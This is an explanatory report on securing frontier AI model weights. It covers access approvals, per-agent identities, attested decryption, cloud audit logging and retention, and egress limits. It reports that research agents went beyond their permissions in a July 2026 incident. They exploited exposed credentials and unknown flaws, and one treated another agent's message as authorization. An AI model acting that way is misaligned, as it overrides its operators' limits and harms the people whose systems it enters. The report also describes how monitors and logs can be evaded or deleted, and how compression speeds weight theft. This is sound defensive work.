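Anthropic has published the most detail. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it. The standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which tied stricter protections to more dangerous capabilities. The security half of the standard is meant to prevent theft of the weights, and Anthropic says it uses more than 100 controls for this, including two-party authorization, software allowlisting and limits on how fast data can leave the network.

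Which attackers the controls are meant to stop matters more than how many controls there are. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state-sponsored groups that use broad attacks against many targets. It excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new kinds of attack, as well as state programs that target Anthropic specifically.

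Anthropic promises "robust controls" against basic insiders, whom it defines as people without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it. The researcher in the earlier example would therefore be outside its scope, because she can request access. Two-party authorization still applies to her and might well stop her, but Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against her if she tries to steal the weights.

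Anthropic says the second approval makes a compromise of one user's account less likely to expose the weights. The approval is mainly a defence against outsiders who take over an employee's account. Anthropic said at the time that it would continue to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on reviewing access after granting it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that training a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to its weights. Their remedy is to apply least privilege to buildings and clusters as well as software, and to grant access only for as long as someone needs it. A dedicated team continuously monitors who can reach each part of the model infrastructure and how they use that access. It looks for permissions to remove and for unusual behaviour that might mean someone has tricked an employee.

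Reviewing permissions after they are granted can find problems that an approval can't. Someone who approves access to a checkpoint in January can't know that the researcher will stop using it in March, but a review team can see this and withdraw the permission. A company with valuable weights needs approvals as well as reviews, because someone who shouldn't have access can copy a file in much less time than reviewers take to notice.

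After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls, and by July 23, 2026, it had locked down the weights of the family of research models involved. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model responsible and of models derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original research locations and began replacing the checkpoints' encryption keys so that the old ones would no longer work. Removing the copies mattered because securing the main store would have done little while copies remained in researchers' folders.

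In August, OpenAI said more generally that it was "further controlling access to model weights" across its research infrastructure, but it did not say who must approve access. It said its whole response to the incident, of which this was a small part, had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

The companies' documents give a patchy answer to the question of who requires two approvals.

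| Company | Published rule for access to weights | Does it require a second approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hardware key, justification, second person's authorization and automatic expiry (May 2025) | Yes, for any employee who needs access |
| OpenAI | More than one approver for storage that holds weights (June 2024), further restrictions (August 2026) | Yes in 2024, with no number given in 2026 |
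| Google DeepMind | Least privilege, security keys and continuous review (April 2025) | Not mentioned in its description of access control |

Anthropic and OpenAI probably still require a second approval, since both have faced growing pressure to protect their weights. But these statements are one and two years old, and neither proves current practice. Anthropic has also revised the policy behind ASL-3. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant update to the policy so far. Google DeepMind's latest framework adds measures against insiders to the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These measures could include a second approval, but the description of the change doesn't require one.

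### Why an agent needs its own identity

A researcher may have permission to read 30 checkpoints, use 64 accelerators and edit the code that launches models. If she asks an AI agent to chart yesterday's test results, the agent only needs to read one folder, but if it runs under her login, it gets all her other permissions too.

Companies give people broad permissions partly because people are slow and usually know when they shouldn't access something. An agent can try thousands of actions in an hour and may use any permission it has to complete its task. It also reads web pages, files and messages written by other people or agents, any of which might contain instructions.

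In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that nobody had authorized this. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated the message as authorization, according to OpenAI. So an approval has to come from the access system, which can check who gave it, and text that an agent reads should never change what the agent is allowed to do.

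Giving the agent its own identity lets the access system limit it to permissions that its user has and its task requires. Records then show which actions were the agent's, and the security team can cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out its user. The identity can also expire when the task ends. If the agent starts other agents, each should receive only part of its permissions. No agent should be able to create accounts, change access rules or approve requests.

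The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* describes Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, which assumes that a capable agent might not share its operators' goals. Under this plan, agents get permissions based on verified behaviour and gain more trust gradually. This is sensible for routine work, but a good record with small permissions is only limited evidence of what an agent would do with large ones, so access to weights should still need a person's approval, however long the agent has behaved well.

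An agent on the researcher's laptop could make the access system prompt her to touch her hardware key, and she might touch it out of habit. The touch shows that someone was at the keyboard, but not that she understood the request. The screen should therefore show both her and the second approver that the request comes from an agent, and name the checkpoint requested.

Asking a person about every action would soon produce the same habit, so some companies use another model to sort the requests. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need higher permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That is encouraging, but a single missed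 action may be enough for an agent to obtain a better credential.

A more basic limit of narrow identities is that they can't guarantee an agent will stay within the permissions it was given. In July, the agents went beyond the permissions OpenAI had given them by finding other people's exposed credentials and exploiting previously unknown flaws. A narrow identity still means an agent must take more steps to reach the weights, and each extra step gives monitoring another chance to catch it.

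If each agent gets its own identity and 500 researchers each start ten agents a day, the company creates 5,000 identities a day, too many to set up by hand. The software that starts an agent has to create its identity from a template for that kind of task and delete it afterwards. Writing good templates is most of the work of managing these identities. If the templates allow too little access, researchers will go back to lending agents their own logins.

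### Encrypted weights and attested servers

All these controls depend on the access system granting and denying requests correctly. Attestation-gated decryption adds a safeguard in case someone obtains the weights file anyway.

Cloud companies already encrypt stored files, but the storage service normally decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it. With attestation-gated decryption, an account that reads the file gets only scrambled data. The key sits in a separate service, which releases it only to a server that can prove what software it is running. The exchange works roughly as follows:

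1. As the server starts, a security component in its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Changing even one character of the software gives a different fingerprint.
2. The server asks the key service for the key, and the key service replies with a random number.
3. The security component signs the fingerprints and the random number with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. The random number prevents someone from reusing an old, valid answer.
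4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only that server's protected memory can open. The server decrypts the weights there.

A thief who copies the file to a private server can't load it, because the server won't have the right fingerprints. An engineer who changes the serving program to write the weights to disk can't load the file either, unless the changed program gets onto the approved list.

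However, the method doesn't by itself prevent unregistered instances inside the company. Someone could start an exact second copy of the approved software on the same kind of server, and its fingerprints would match. To stop that, the key service also has to check the model registry and refuse any server without a deployment number. An unregistered copy then can't load the weights, which is a much stronger control than finding it in the next day's comparison of records.

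There is little public evidence that AI labs protect their main weight stores in this way. AWS comes closest, since it attests the Bedrock services that handle weights, but a company can use attestation to check its servers without making the decryption key depend on the result. Anthropic listed encryption among its ASL-3 measures in 2025 but did not describe keys that depend on attestation. *Guillotine* (2025), a paper on containing malicious AI systems, summarizes a well-known set of five security levels for model weights. Only the top two require running models in confidential computing, meaning protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, so it evidently counts as an advanced measure in that scheme.

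Approving software by its fingerprint is hardest to introduce on research clusters. A customer service might run the same software for a week, while researchers change their code many times a day, and each change produces a new fingerprint. The company could approve only the lower layers, such as the operating system and a loading program, but the researchers' own code would then run next to decrypted weights without approval.

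Whoever maintains the list of approved software can also read the weights by approving a program that copies them. Changes to the list therefore need two people, as do changes to the key service. An approved program may still contain a fault that leaks the weights, and someone with a stolen API key can still use the model normally because the server answering the requests is genuine. These controls also don't protect decrypted copies that already exist elsewhere, so it makes sense to search for old copies before relying on the new keys.

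Attestation also makes the key service critical to keeping customers online. If the service fails, running instances continue but new ones can't start. If an engineer forgets to register an update, the updated servers can't load the model.

### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

Most of a lab's access controls apply to its own employees, but its weights are often stored in data centers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

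He started from Anthropic's promise to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. The promise makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. Because Claude was available in many cloud regions, he thought its weights were probably in many ordinary data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of the hosts ordered a team to take the weights, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine that held them, and that a competent team could then extract them without great difficulty.

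Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of this, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He mainly objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, and he did not call the company reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners, but Anthropic's report on the standard lists what partners must have, including role-based access, protections against their own insiders, audit logs and approval controls for model deployments. These requirements show that Anthropic didn't hand over its weights without safeguards. They are less convincing as protection in Habryka's scenario,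 in which the host's management orders the theft, because that management also runs the controls.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said this scenario was outside the policy's scope because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders. He doubted the hosts had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would agree to it. His main concern for models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he didn't think the hosts' executives added much to that risk.

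Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about what "insider" meant. Habryka took it to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors, and said that everyone he had asked read it the same way. As he understood Karnofsky's definition, it expanded the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky thought his reading was natural, because people with authorized access pose similar problems wherever they work. He denied that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

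Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording. The policy introduces its definitions of insiders in a note on "internal employees" and deals with hosts separately, under third-party environments. A reader would not guess that an Amazon executive counts as an Anthropic insider. Karnofsky accepted that the policy might need clarification and said he would argue for clarifying it in the next version.

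That doesn't show that Anthropic broke its commitment. Later in the discussion, Karnofsky said he considered the standard to cover partner employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, but noted that the judgement wasn't his to make. The disagreement then shifted from definitions to hardware, which probably should have been its subject from the beginning.

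One participant pointed out that AWS had designed its servers so that no employee can log in and read customer data. NCC Group, a security company, had reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. Standing at a server doesn't give a technician access to its memory. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which describes what data centres would need in order to resist such attackers, as a sign that current data centres fall short.

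Both may be right, because they had different attackers in mind. A technician acting alone, with a few minutes at a rack and colleagues nearby, would struggle to get weights out of a server built like AWS's. A team with management's support could take the machine to a laboratory and work on it for weeks. The review of AWS's design is good evidence about the technician but weak evidence about the team. Attestation-gated decryption has the same limit, since the weights must be in decrypted form somewhere in the machine while the model runs.

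A lab should stop using one word for all these people. For each host, it should state whether its security promise covers a technician acting alone and whether it covers an order from the host's management. If the promise doesn't cover the host's management, the lab can still keep its most sensitive unreleased checkpoints off that host's machines.

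## Recording what people, programs and models do

Only logs show what people, programs and agents did with the access they were given. The approval record for a researcher's four-hour credential looks the same whether the researcher read a checkpoint once or copied it to three places. The logs that would show the difference come from several separate systems, and cloud companies leave some of the most useful logs off until the customer turns them on.

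### Changes to servers and permissions

A control-plane audit log records each time someone creates, changes or deletes a cloud resource, for example by launching a server or giving a colleague permission to read a storage folder. Each entry normally includes the time, the action, the resource, the identity that made the change and the network address it came from. Investigators use this log to find out who launched a server or gave an account access to the model's weights.

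AWS and Google Cloud both keep these logs by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a searchable record of the past 90 days that nobody can alter. The record covers one region at a time, so an investigator who searches only the company's usual region will miss a server that someone launched in another region. To keep a longer record, the customer has to set up a "trail" or a similar store, according to *How CloudTrail works*.

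According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Admin Activity logs record changes that users make, and System Event logs record changes that Google's own systems make, such as adding servers when demand rises. Customers can't turn off either type, and Google Cloud keeps both for 400 days. If a group of servers grows automatically, the System Event entry won't identify a person, so an investigator has to look for whoever set up the group.

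Google also writes a Policy Denied entry when a security policy blocks a user or service account. Repeated denials can be an early sign that someone is testing what an account can reach. But when a person tries to read something without permission, Google may hide their email address in the log, so the security team might know that somebody tried to read a checkpoint but not who it was. Google doesn't hide the email addresses of service accounts.

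### Reads of the weights

A storage-read log records the file's name, the time and the identity that read it whenever a person or program opens a stored file. It is the only cloud log that directly shows which model checkpoint someone loaded or copied, but AWS and Google both leave it off by default.

On AWS, these reads count as data events. Recording them costs extra, and the customer must add each type of resource explicitly, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. AWS notes elsewhere that they never appear in the free 90-day history. An investigator who looks there could therefore wrongly conclude that nobody read the weights.

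Customers can save money by logging only certain storage buckets (containers for files) or only writes. If a researcher copies a checkpoint into a bucket that isn't logged, later reads of the copy aren't recorded. A log of writes alone is nearly useless against theft, because stealing a model only requires reading it.

Google's equivalent, the Data Access log, is off by default for everything except BigQuery, its data warehouse, because the logs can be very large. Even when it is on, the log doesn't record access to files that a company has made public. If someone exposes a checkpoint by mistake, the company can't use this log to find out whether anyone downloaded it.

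Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends turning on Data Access logs where possible, but suggests that customers can probably exclude them in development projects to save money. Excluding them is sensible for most companies but bad for an AI lab, because its development projects hold its unreleased checkpoints.

Logging only reads of the weights is cheap. If a checkpoint consists of 1,000 files and staff load checkpoints 500 times a day, the log grows by 500,000 entries a day, or about half a gigabyte at one kilobyte each. Including reads of training data makes the logs enormous, since a training run may read billions of small files. A lab that can't afford to log everything should log every read in the buckets that hold weights and leave out the training data.

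### Requests to a running model

An invocation log records each request sent to a model. AWS, Google and Microsoft can all record the text of prompts and answers for their customers, but none does so by default.

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists the fields in Bedrock's invocation logs, including the time, account, region, model, caller's identity, number of tokens, prompt and answer. AWS fills in every field except an optional set of labels, such as a team name. The caller supplies these labels and can write anything in them, so investigators can't rely on them.

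Bedrock's log covers only requests through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. AWS says it does not currently capture requests through others, such as bedrock-mantle. A company could turn logging on, see normal entries and still have no record of an application that uses a different endpoint. The company should either block the endpoints that AWS doesn't log or record those requests in its own software.

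Google's logging is also off until the customer configures it, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*. The customer then chooses what fraction of requests to record. If that fraction is one in ten, an intruder who sends 20 requests has a 12% chance of leaving no entry, and leaves two on average. Sampling is fine for checking the quality of a model's answers, but a security team should record every request.

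Google's log table has columns for the model, time, prompt and answer, but Google Cloud lists no column for the caller. To find out who sent a prompt, an investigator has to match its time against another log. Google doesn't record a prompt and answer that together exceed 10 MB, and it can't log requests to Claude through its global endpoint.

A company that deploys its own model on Google's platform has more settings to check. According to Google Cloud's *Use online inference logging*, Google by default keeps the messages that the model's software prints, at least on the main version of the service, but does not record each request's time and delay. Recording prompts and answers requires a third setting.

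Azure doesn't send logs for its AI services anywhere until the customer chooses a destination, according to the developer blog post *Azure AI Foundry Diagnostic Logging with Terraform*. Even then, the logs leave out prompts and answers, as Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* points out. To record that text, the customer has to send requests through a gateway called API Management and turn on message logging there, as Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* explains. The gateway can log only the requests that pass through it, so the customer also has to stop staff and programs from calling the model directly.

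| Record | On by default? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS control-plane events | Yes | 90 days, or longer with a trail |
| Google Cloud control-plane changes | Yes, and customers can't turn it off | 400 days |
| AWS storage reads | No | As long as the customer keeps the files |
| Google Cloud storage reads | No | 30 days, adjustable in a project from 1 to 3,650 |
| Prompts and answers on Amazon Bedrock | No | As long as the customer keeps them |
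| Prompts and answers on Google Cloud | No | As long as the customer keeps the table |
| Prompts and answers on Azure | No | As long as the customer's log store allows |

### What the machines and the network show

Host telemetry comes from the server itself. It records when a user logs in or a program starts, and can show which program opened a file. Accelerator telemetry consists of regular readings of each chip's memory, workload and power, taken whether or not anything has happened. If the readings are 15 minutes apart, there is a one in three chance that they will miss a model that occupies a chip for 10 minutes.

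A network flow record summarizes a connection between two machines. It holds their addresses, the start and end times and the amount of data transferred, but none of the content. It can show, for example, that an unfamiliar machine exchanged data with a model's endpoint for an hour.

The company normally has to install or turn on all of these. CloudTrail can also record "network activity events", which AWS describes as requests that reach its services through a customer's private network connection, including those AWS refused.

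### An instance that starts at 02:00

Suppose a model instance starts at 02:00 on eight accelerators in a research cluster, under a job called "weekly-eval". The next morning, nobody on the evaluation team remembers starting it. The cloud company's control-plane log has no record of the launch because the servers were already running. The security team has to work out what happened from the other logs.

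| Time | Log | What it shows | What the team loses if the log is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:58 | Identity provider | A researcher's agent got a credential for a service account called eval-runner | Which of the 30 people and agents allowed to use eval-runner was responsible |
| 02:00 | Scheduler | eval-runner submitted the job and asked for eight accelerators | Which account started the instance |
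| 02:01 | Storage reads | eval-runner read all 1,000 files of an unreleased checkpoint | Which weights the instance loaded |
| 02:06 | Accelerator telemetry | The memory of eight chips filled up | Confirmation that the model loaded |
| 02:10 to 03:40 | Network flow | One other machine in the cluster connected to the endpoint | A way to find the caller if the invocation log is missing |
| 02:10 to 03:40 | Invocation log | A second agent sent 340 prompts, all ordinary test questions | Who called the model and what they sent |

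The researcher had asked her agent to compare two released models overnight, and the agent had picked the wrong checkpoint. With all six logs, the team could establish this in an hour. Without the invocation log, the team would know that two agents had used an unreleased model for 90 minutes in the middle of the night, but not why, so it would have to treat the case as a possible rogue deployment.

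Without the storage-read log, the team might never have opened a case, because only the checkpoint was wrong. The job had a familiar name, used a normal number of chips, and ran test questions at night, as a weekly evaluation would.

The invocation log is the log most likely to be missing in a research cluster. AWS and Google log requests to models on their own AI services, but when a researcher or agent starts a model directly on a cluster machine, nothing records the prompts unless the serving program does. The company should therefore build logging into its standard serving program and investigate any endpoint that has network traffic but no invocation entries.

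The servers' clocks also have to agree. If the storage system's clock runs five minutes slow, the checkpoint appears to have been read before the job that read it started, and the team may mistakenly look for another reader.

### How long to keep the records

Suppose the first suspicious read of a checkpoint happens on March 1 and the company opens an investigation on April 24. If it keeps logs for 30 days, the oldest surviving entries date from March 25. The company has lost the entries from the first 24 days, which are the most likely to show how the intruder got in.

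Log entries keep expiring during the investigation. If the team spends two weeks interviewing people before anyone copies the logs, it loses another 14 days of entries, bringing the total to 38 days. Someone should extend the retention period or copy the logs within the first hour, even though the alarm may turn out to be false.

Different retention periods can also leave a misleading record. On Google Cloud, with default retention, the company in this example would still have its control-plane log from March 1, but not its storage-read log. It could see that an administrator had granted an account access to the weights, but not whether the account had used that access.

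Delays of this length are realistic. METR took weeks to notice heavy use of its stolen key, and quietly copying a checkpoint leaves much less for the victim to notice.

Prompt text takes up most of the space in the logs. A service with 10 million requests a day, at 20 kilobytes each, produces 200 gigabytes of text a day, or 80 terabytes over 400 days. The other fields, such as the caller, model and time, might take half a kilobyte per request, or 2 terabytes over the same period. Most companies should keep those fields for at least 400 days and the full text for a shorter time. Bedrock writes both into the same entry, so the company has to copy the short fields to a separate store before it deletes the text.

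On Google Cloud, companies can change the 30-day retention period only for logs stored in a project. A company that collects logs at the folder or organization level has to send them to a project to keep them longer.

### Stopping people from changing the logs

An intruder with administrator rights on a cluster, as OpenAI's agents had in July, can reach any log stored only there, and someone who can delete the logs can hide whatever else they did. Servers should therefore send their logs within seconds to a separate account that the cluster's administrators can't sign in to.

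AWS lets customers send Bedrock invocation logs only to storage in the same account and region as the requests, so anyone who takes over that account could use a model and then delete the logs. The company therefore needs to copy each entry to a separate logging account immediately. On Google Cloud, a company can route logs from every project in the organization, including projects created later, to one place.

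The logging account should keep its files in write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. This protects stored entries from the account's own administrators. An attacker who controls a server can still make it send false entries or none at all, so the team also needs to notice when a busy server stops sending entries.

Someone with the right permission on Google Cloud can cause log entries to be lost without deleting them, either by shortening a project's retention to one day or by turning off its Data Access logs. Nobody can turn off Admin Activity logs, which record changes to a project's configuration, so they are a good place to watch for someone disabling other logs.

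Very few people should be able to change log settings, and none of them should also manage the weights. Changing how long logs are kept should require two people. More people need to read the logs, but they don't need to read everything. Google requires a separate role for reading Data Access logs and lets customers hide individual fields, so an analyst could count requests without seeing prompts. Stored prompts need much stricter protection than the rest of the logs, because they contain passwords, contracts and medical questions that people have pasted into the model.

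Write-once storage also prevents the company from deleting a prompt early if a customer or a court asks. The company should lock the short fields for the full 400 days and the text only for as long as it has promised to keep it.

### Customers who don't want their prompts stored

Banks, hospitals and law firms often refuse to let an AI company store what they send. The usual solution is a zero-data-retention contract, under which the AI company doesn't keep prompts and answers after it has processed a request. OpenAI also promises that its staff can't review the content, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), though the promise has a footnote. Anthropic's version has exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks. Without such a contract, Anthropic normally deletes API prompts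 and answers within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

These contracts limit what the AI company keeps. The customer can still log its own prompts. A bank should do so, because without those logs nobody can investigate when an employee misuses the model or someone steals a key.

An AI company that keeps no record of requests can check each one as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide the work into 50 requests that each look harmless. In June 2026, Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days' data retention for all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including use through other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that this overrode zero-retention contracts that customers had already negotiated.

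OpenAI has tried to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. In August, it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI says customers who use it have to provide storage that they control. "Zero retention" therefore describes only what OpenAI keeps, because the monitoring still depends on stored data.

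Anthropic announced a similar arrangement the next month. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked on the design with more than 100 customers and will store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that customers can hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the arrangement, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

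CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, which overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models designated as late as November 2026, still sets a 30-day minimum by default. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications. For those customers, Anthropic is temporarily accepting the risk that led it to require retention in June. This is probably reasonable, because Anthropic chooses the customers and still checks each request, but if someone stole one of these customers' keys, the thief's requests wouldn't be retained either.

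Storing the data with the customer is a good compromise if the customer is honest, but a customer that misuses the model has the evidence in its own account. The AI company therefore has to be able to tell when records are missing and cut off the service if they are.

The cloud that hosts a model can also affect who reads its prompts and answers. On Google Cloud, a customer who wants certain Claude models must agree to share prompts and answers with Anthropic's trust and safety team, and Google sends them in real time. On Bedrock, AWS keeps Fable's prompts itself, but the customer must choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which AWS says instructs it to share data as the model's provider requires. Under those terms, AWS could later share prompts that it now keeps itself, which matters for customers with confidential data.

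### The companies' own staff and agents

Public evidence doesn't show that AI companies record their own employees' and agents' use of models more fully than customers' use, even though they don't need a customer's permission to log internal use.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on LessWrong, argues from public materials that companies leave most of their internal AI use unmonitored, even when models write security-critical code or analyze safety tests. It asks companies to at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyze the logs and follow up on anything worrying. A company may well have good logs it hasn't made public, so the post is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do.

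OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover every research run that used tools. Anthropic's 30-day minimum retention period applies wherever it offers a Covered Model, but the policy sets no such period for models that its researchers run before release. The public therefore knows less about how long Anthropic keeps records of agents working on its code than about how long it keeps customers' prompts.

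Companies that buy AI tools for their staff have similar gaps. In Google's Gemini Enterprise, an administrator has to turn on logging of prompts and answers, and separately turn on logs of what users read and write during chats, according to IT Brief UK. Google also offers servers that let agents use its cloud services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Those servers write to the Data Access logs, which are off by default, so a company could give an agent access to its cloud and have no record of what the agent read there.

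An agent's log should show which model the agent runs on, whose task it is doing, which agent started it, and every tool it uses with the result, as well as the prompt and final answer. If a company runs 5,000 agents a day and each uses tools 200 times, the log grows by a million entries a day. At two kilobytes each, they take up about 2 gigabytes, so cost is not a good reason to leave them out.

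Employees' privacy is a reason for caution in recording what they ask a model. People ask a company's model about their health, their pay and their problems with a manager. If they think the manager can read the questions, some will switch to a private account that the company can't log. The company should record everything but let investigators open the text only for a specific case and with a second person's approval. It should also log who reads the text, and tell staff about these rules before they start using the model.

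## Limiting what can leave the network

A company can use logs to detect that someone copied a checkpoint, but not to recover the copy. To prevent theft of its weights, it has to control traffic at the edge of its network by restricting where data may go and how fast it may leave. Restricting destinations also limits what AI agents can do to other people's systems, which has mattered as much as preventing theft since July 2026.

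### Approved destinations only

Under deny-by-default networking, a server can connect only to destinations that someone has approved. Many office networks instead let a computer connect to any address that isn't on a ban list. A ban list is a poor defence against theft because a thief can rent a new address in minutes, before anyone knows to ban it.

Suppose a job in a research cluster tries to send a file to an unfamiliar address. A firewall compares the destination with its approved list, finds no match, drops the connection and records the attempt. Plenty of honest jobs fail in the same way during the first few weeks, so the company has to give them approved routes to the things they need:

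- A private link connects the cluster to a cloud service, such as file storage, without crossing the public internet. The approval should name the company's own storage accounts. If it covers the whole storage service, it also covers accounts that belong to strangers.
- A gateway is a controlled exit that all remaining outbound traffic has to use. The servers behind it have no direct connection to the internet, so one team can filter, measure and log everything in one place.
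- A package mirror is an internal copy of public software. AI research depends on hundreds of free packages, and servers can install them from the mirror instead of contacting the public sites.

OpenAI's research environment had most of these controls before July 2026. Its agents worked in isolated containers whose network settings were separate from the containers, and they installed software from internal mirrors. Some jobs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache, while others were meant to have no internet access. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled connections and access to banned destinations, and to identify which model had done what on the network. It set the rules for each job because some research needed browsing or new packages.

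### Using the size of the weights

An approved route can still carry data that shouldn't leave, so the company also needs to limit how much is sent. Greenblatt proposed this for AI companies in 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, because model weights are very large files, unlike most of the data that defenders try to protect, such as a password or a page of source code, which a thief can send in a moment. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

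Egress bandwidth controls, which limit how much data can leave a network, are among the ASL-3 measures that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when the controls detect unusual bandwidth use. The company hopes to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of the company would struggle to get the model weights out before someone noticed.

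Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the others it introduced at the time, and it gave no figures for the limits. It said one immediate benefit was that staff had to work out how data was leaving its systems before they could restrict it. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that the limits help it prepare for this.

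Sending a file of S bytes over a connection that carries B bits per second takes 8S/B seconds, because a byte is eight bits. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one trillion bytes, or one terabyte.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly the company detects the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, p, of detecting the thief each day. The thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is then (1 − p)^T. The last column below assumes a 10% chance of detection per day.

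| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Thief's chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 99.9% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 91% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 38% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | Under 0.01% |

Cutting the limit from 10 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s does little for a company that needs days to notice a theft, because the transfer still takes only 22 hours. The thief in METR's case used a stolen key for three weeks. A company that slow would need a limit below 4.4 Mbit/s even to notice before the transfer finished.

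These times are upper limits, because a thief can shrink the file before sending it. Brown and colleagues found that weights can be made 16 to 100 times smaller if the thief does some retraining afterwards. The evidence is firmest for the lower figure, which comes from a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that lost little accuracy. Both figures are for models stored at two bytes per parameter, so the one-byte file in the example would shrink by about half as much. Even so, sending it at 10 Mbit/s would take about 32 hours instead of nine days. A company should therefore calculate its limit from a file much smaller than the one it stores.

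Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress and find, but they preferred a hidden watermark that identifies stolen weights. The watermark requires few resources and works reasonably well, but it only helps after the weights have been stolen.

The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving through all exits. If a data centre has 20 exits and each allows 10 Mbit/s, a thief who can use all of them gets 200 Mbit/s and needs 11 hours instead of nine days. IAPS points out that the exits include the management network, which administrators use to control the machines, as well as the main network. Backups and log exports also leave the data centre and are easy to forget when setting the limits.

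Some large transfers are legitimate. A lab that sells its model through another company's cloud has to send that company the weights, which would take more than a week at 10 Mbit/s. Opening a fast route to one named destination for a few hours, with two people's approval, is better than raising the everyday limit. The limit can also allow bursts of traffic from ordinary work if a hard cap applies to the day's total.

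A bandwidth limit depends only on the amount and speed of the data, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes. The limit therefore works on encrypted traffic, and nobody has to read customers' messages, but it can't distinguish a stolen checkpoint from a backup of the same size. To inspect content, a company needs a network tap, which copies the traffic for analysis.

Network taps are cheap at the edge of a data centre, where there is relatively little traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the blogger nacicankaya estimates that they would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost, compared with 0.2–1.5% for tapping the traffic between machines inside. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million at the edge and $20–150 million inside. These estimates are for taps that check how a data centre uses its computing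 power, but the equipment for monitoring what leaves the network would be similar.

### Customers' answers need their own path

Suppose a product sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each. That is 400 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte every two and a half days, at an average of 37 Mbit/s. If the company has a single limit for all outgoing traffic, it can't set that limit below 37 Mbit/s without cutting customers off, so it can't use the safer rows of the table.

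In practice the limit would have to be higher, because customers send more requests at some hours than at others. If the company sets it at 100 Mbit/s, an average of 63 Mbit/s goes unused. A thief could use that spare capacity to send the whole file in about 35 hours without delaying any customers.

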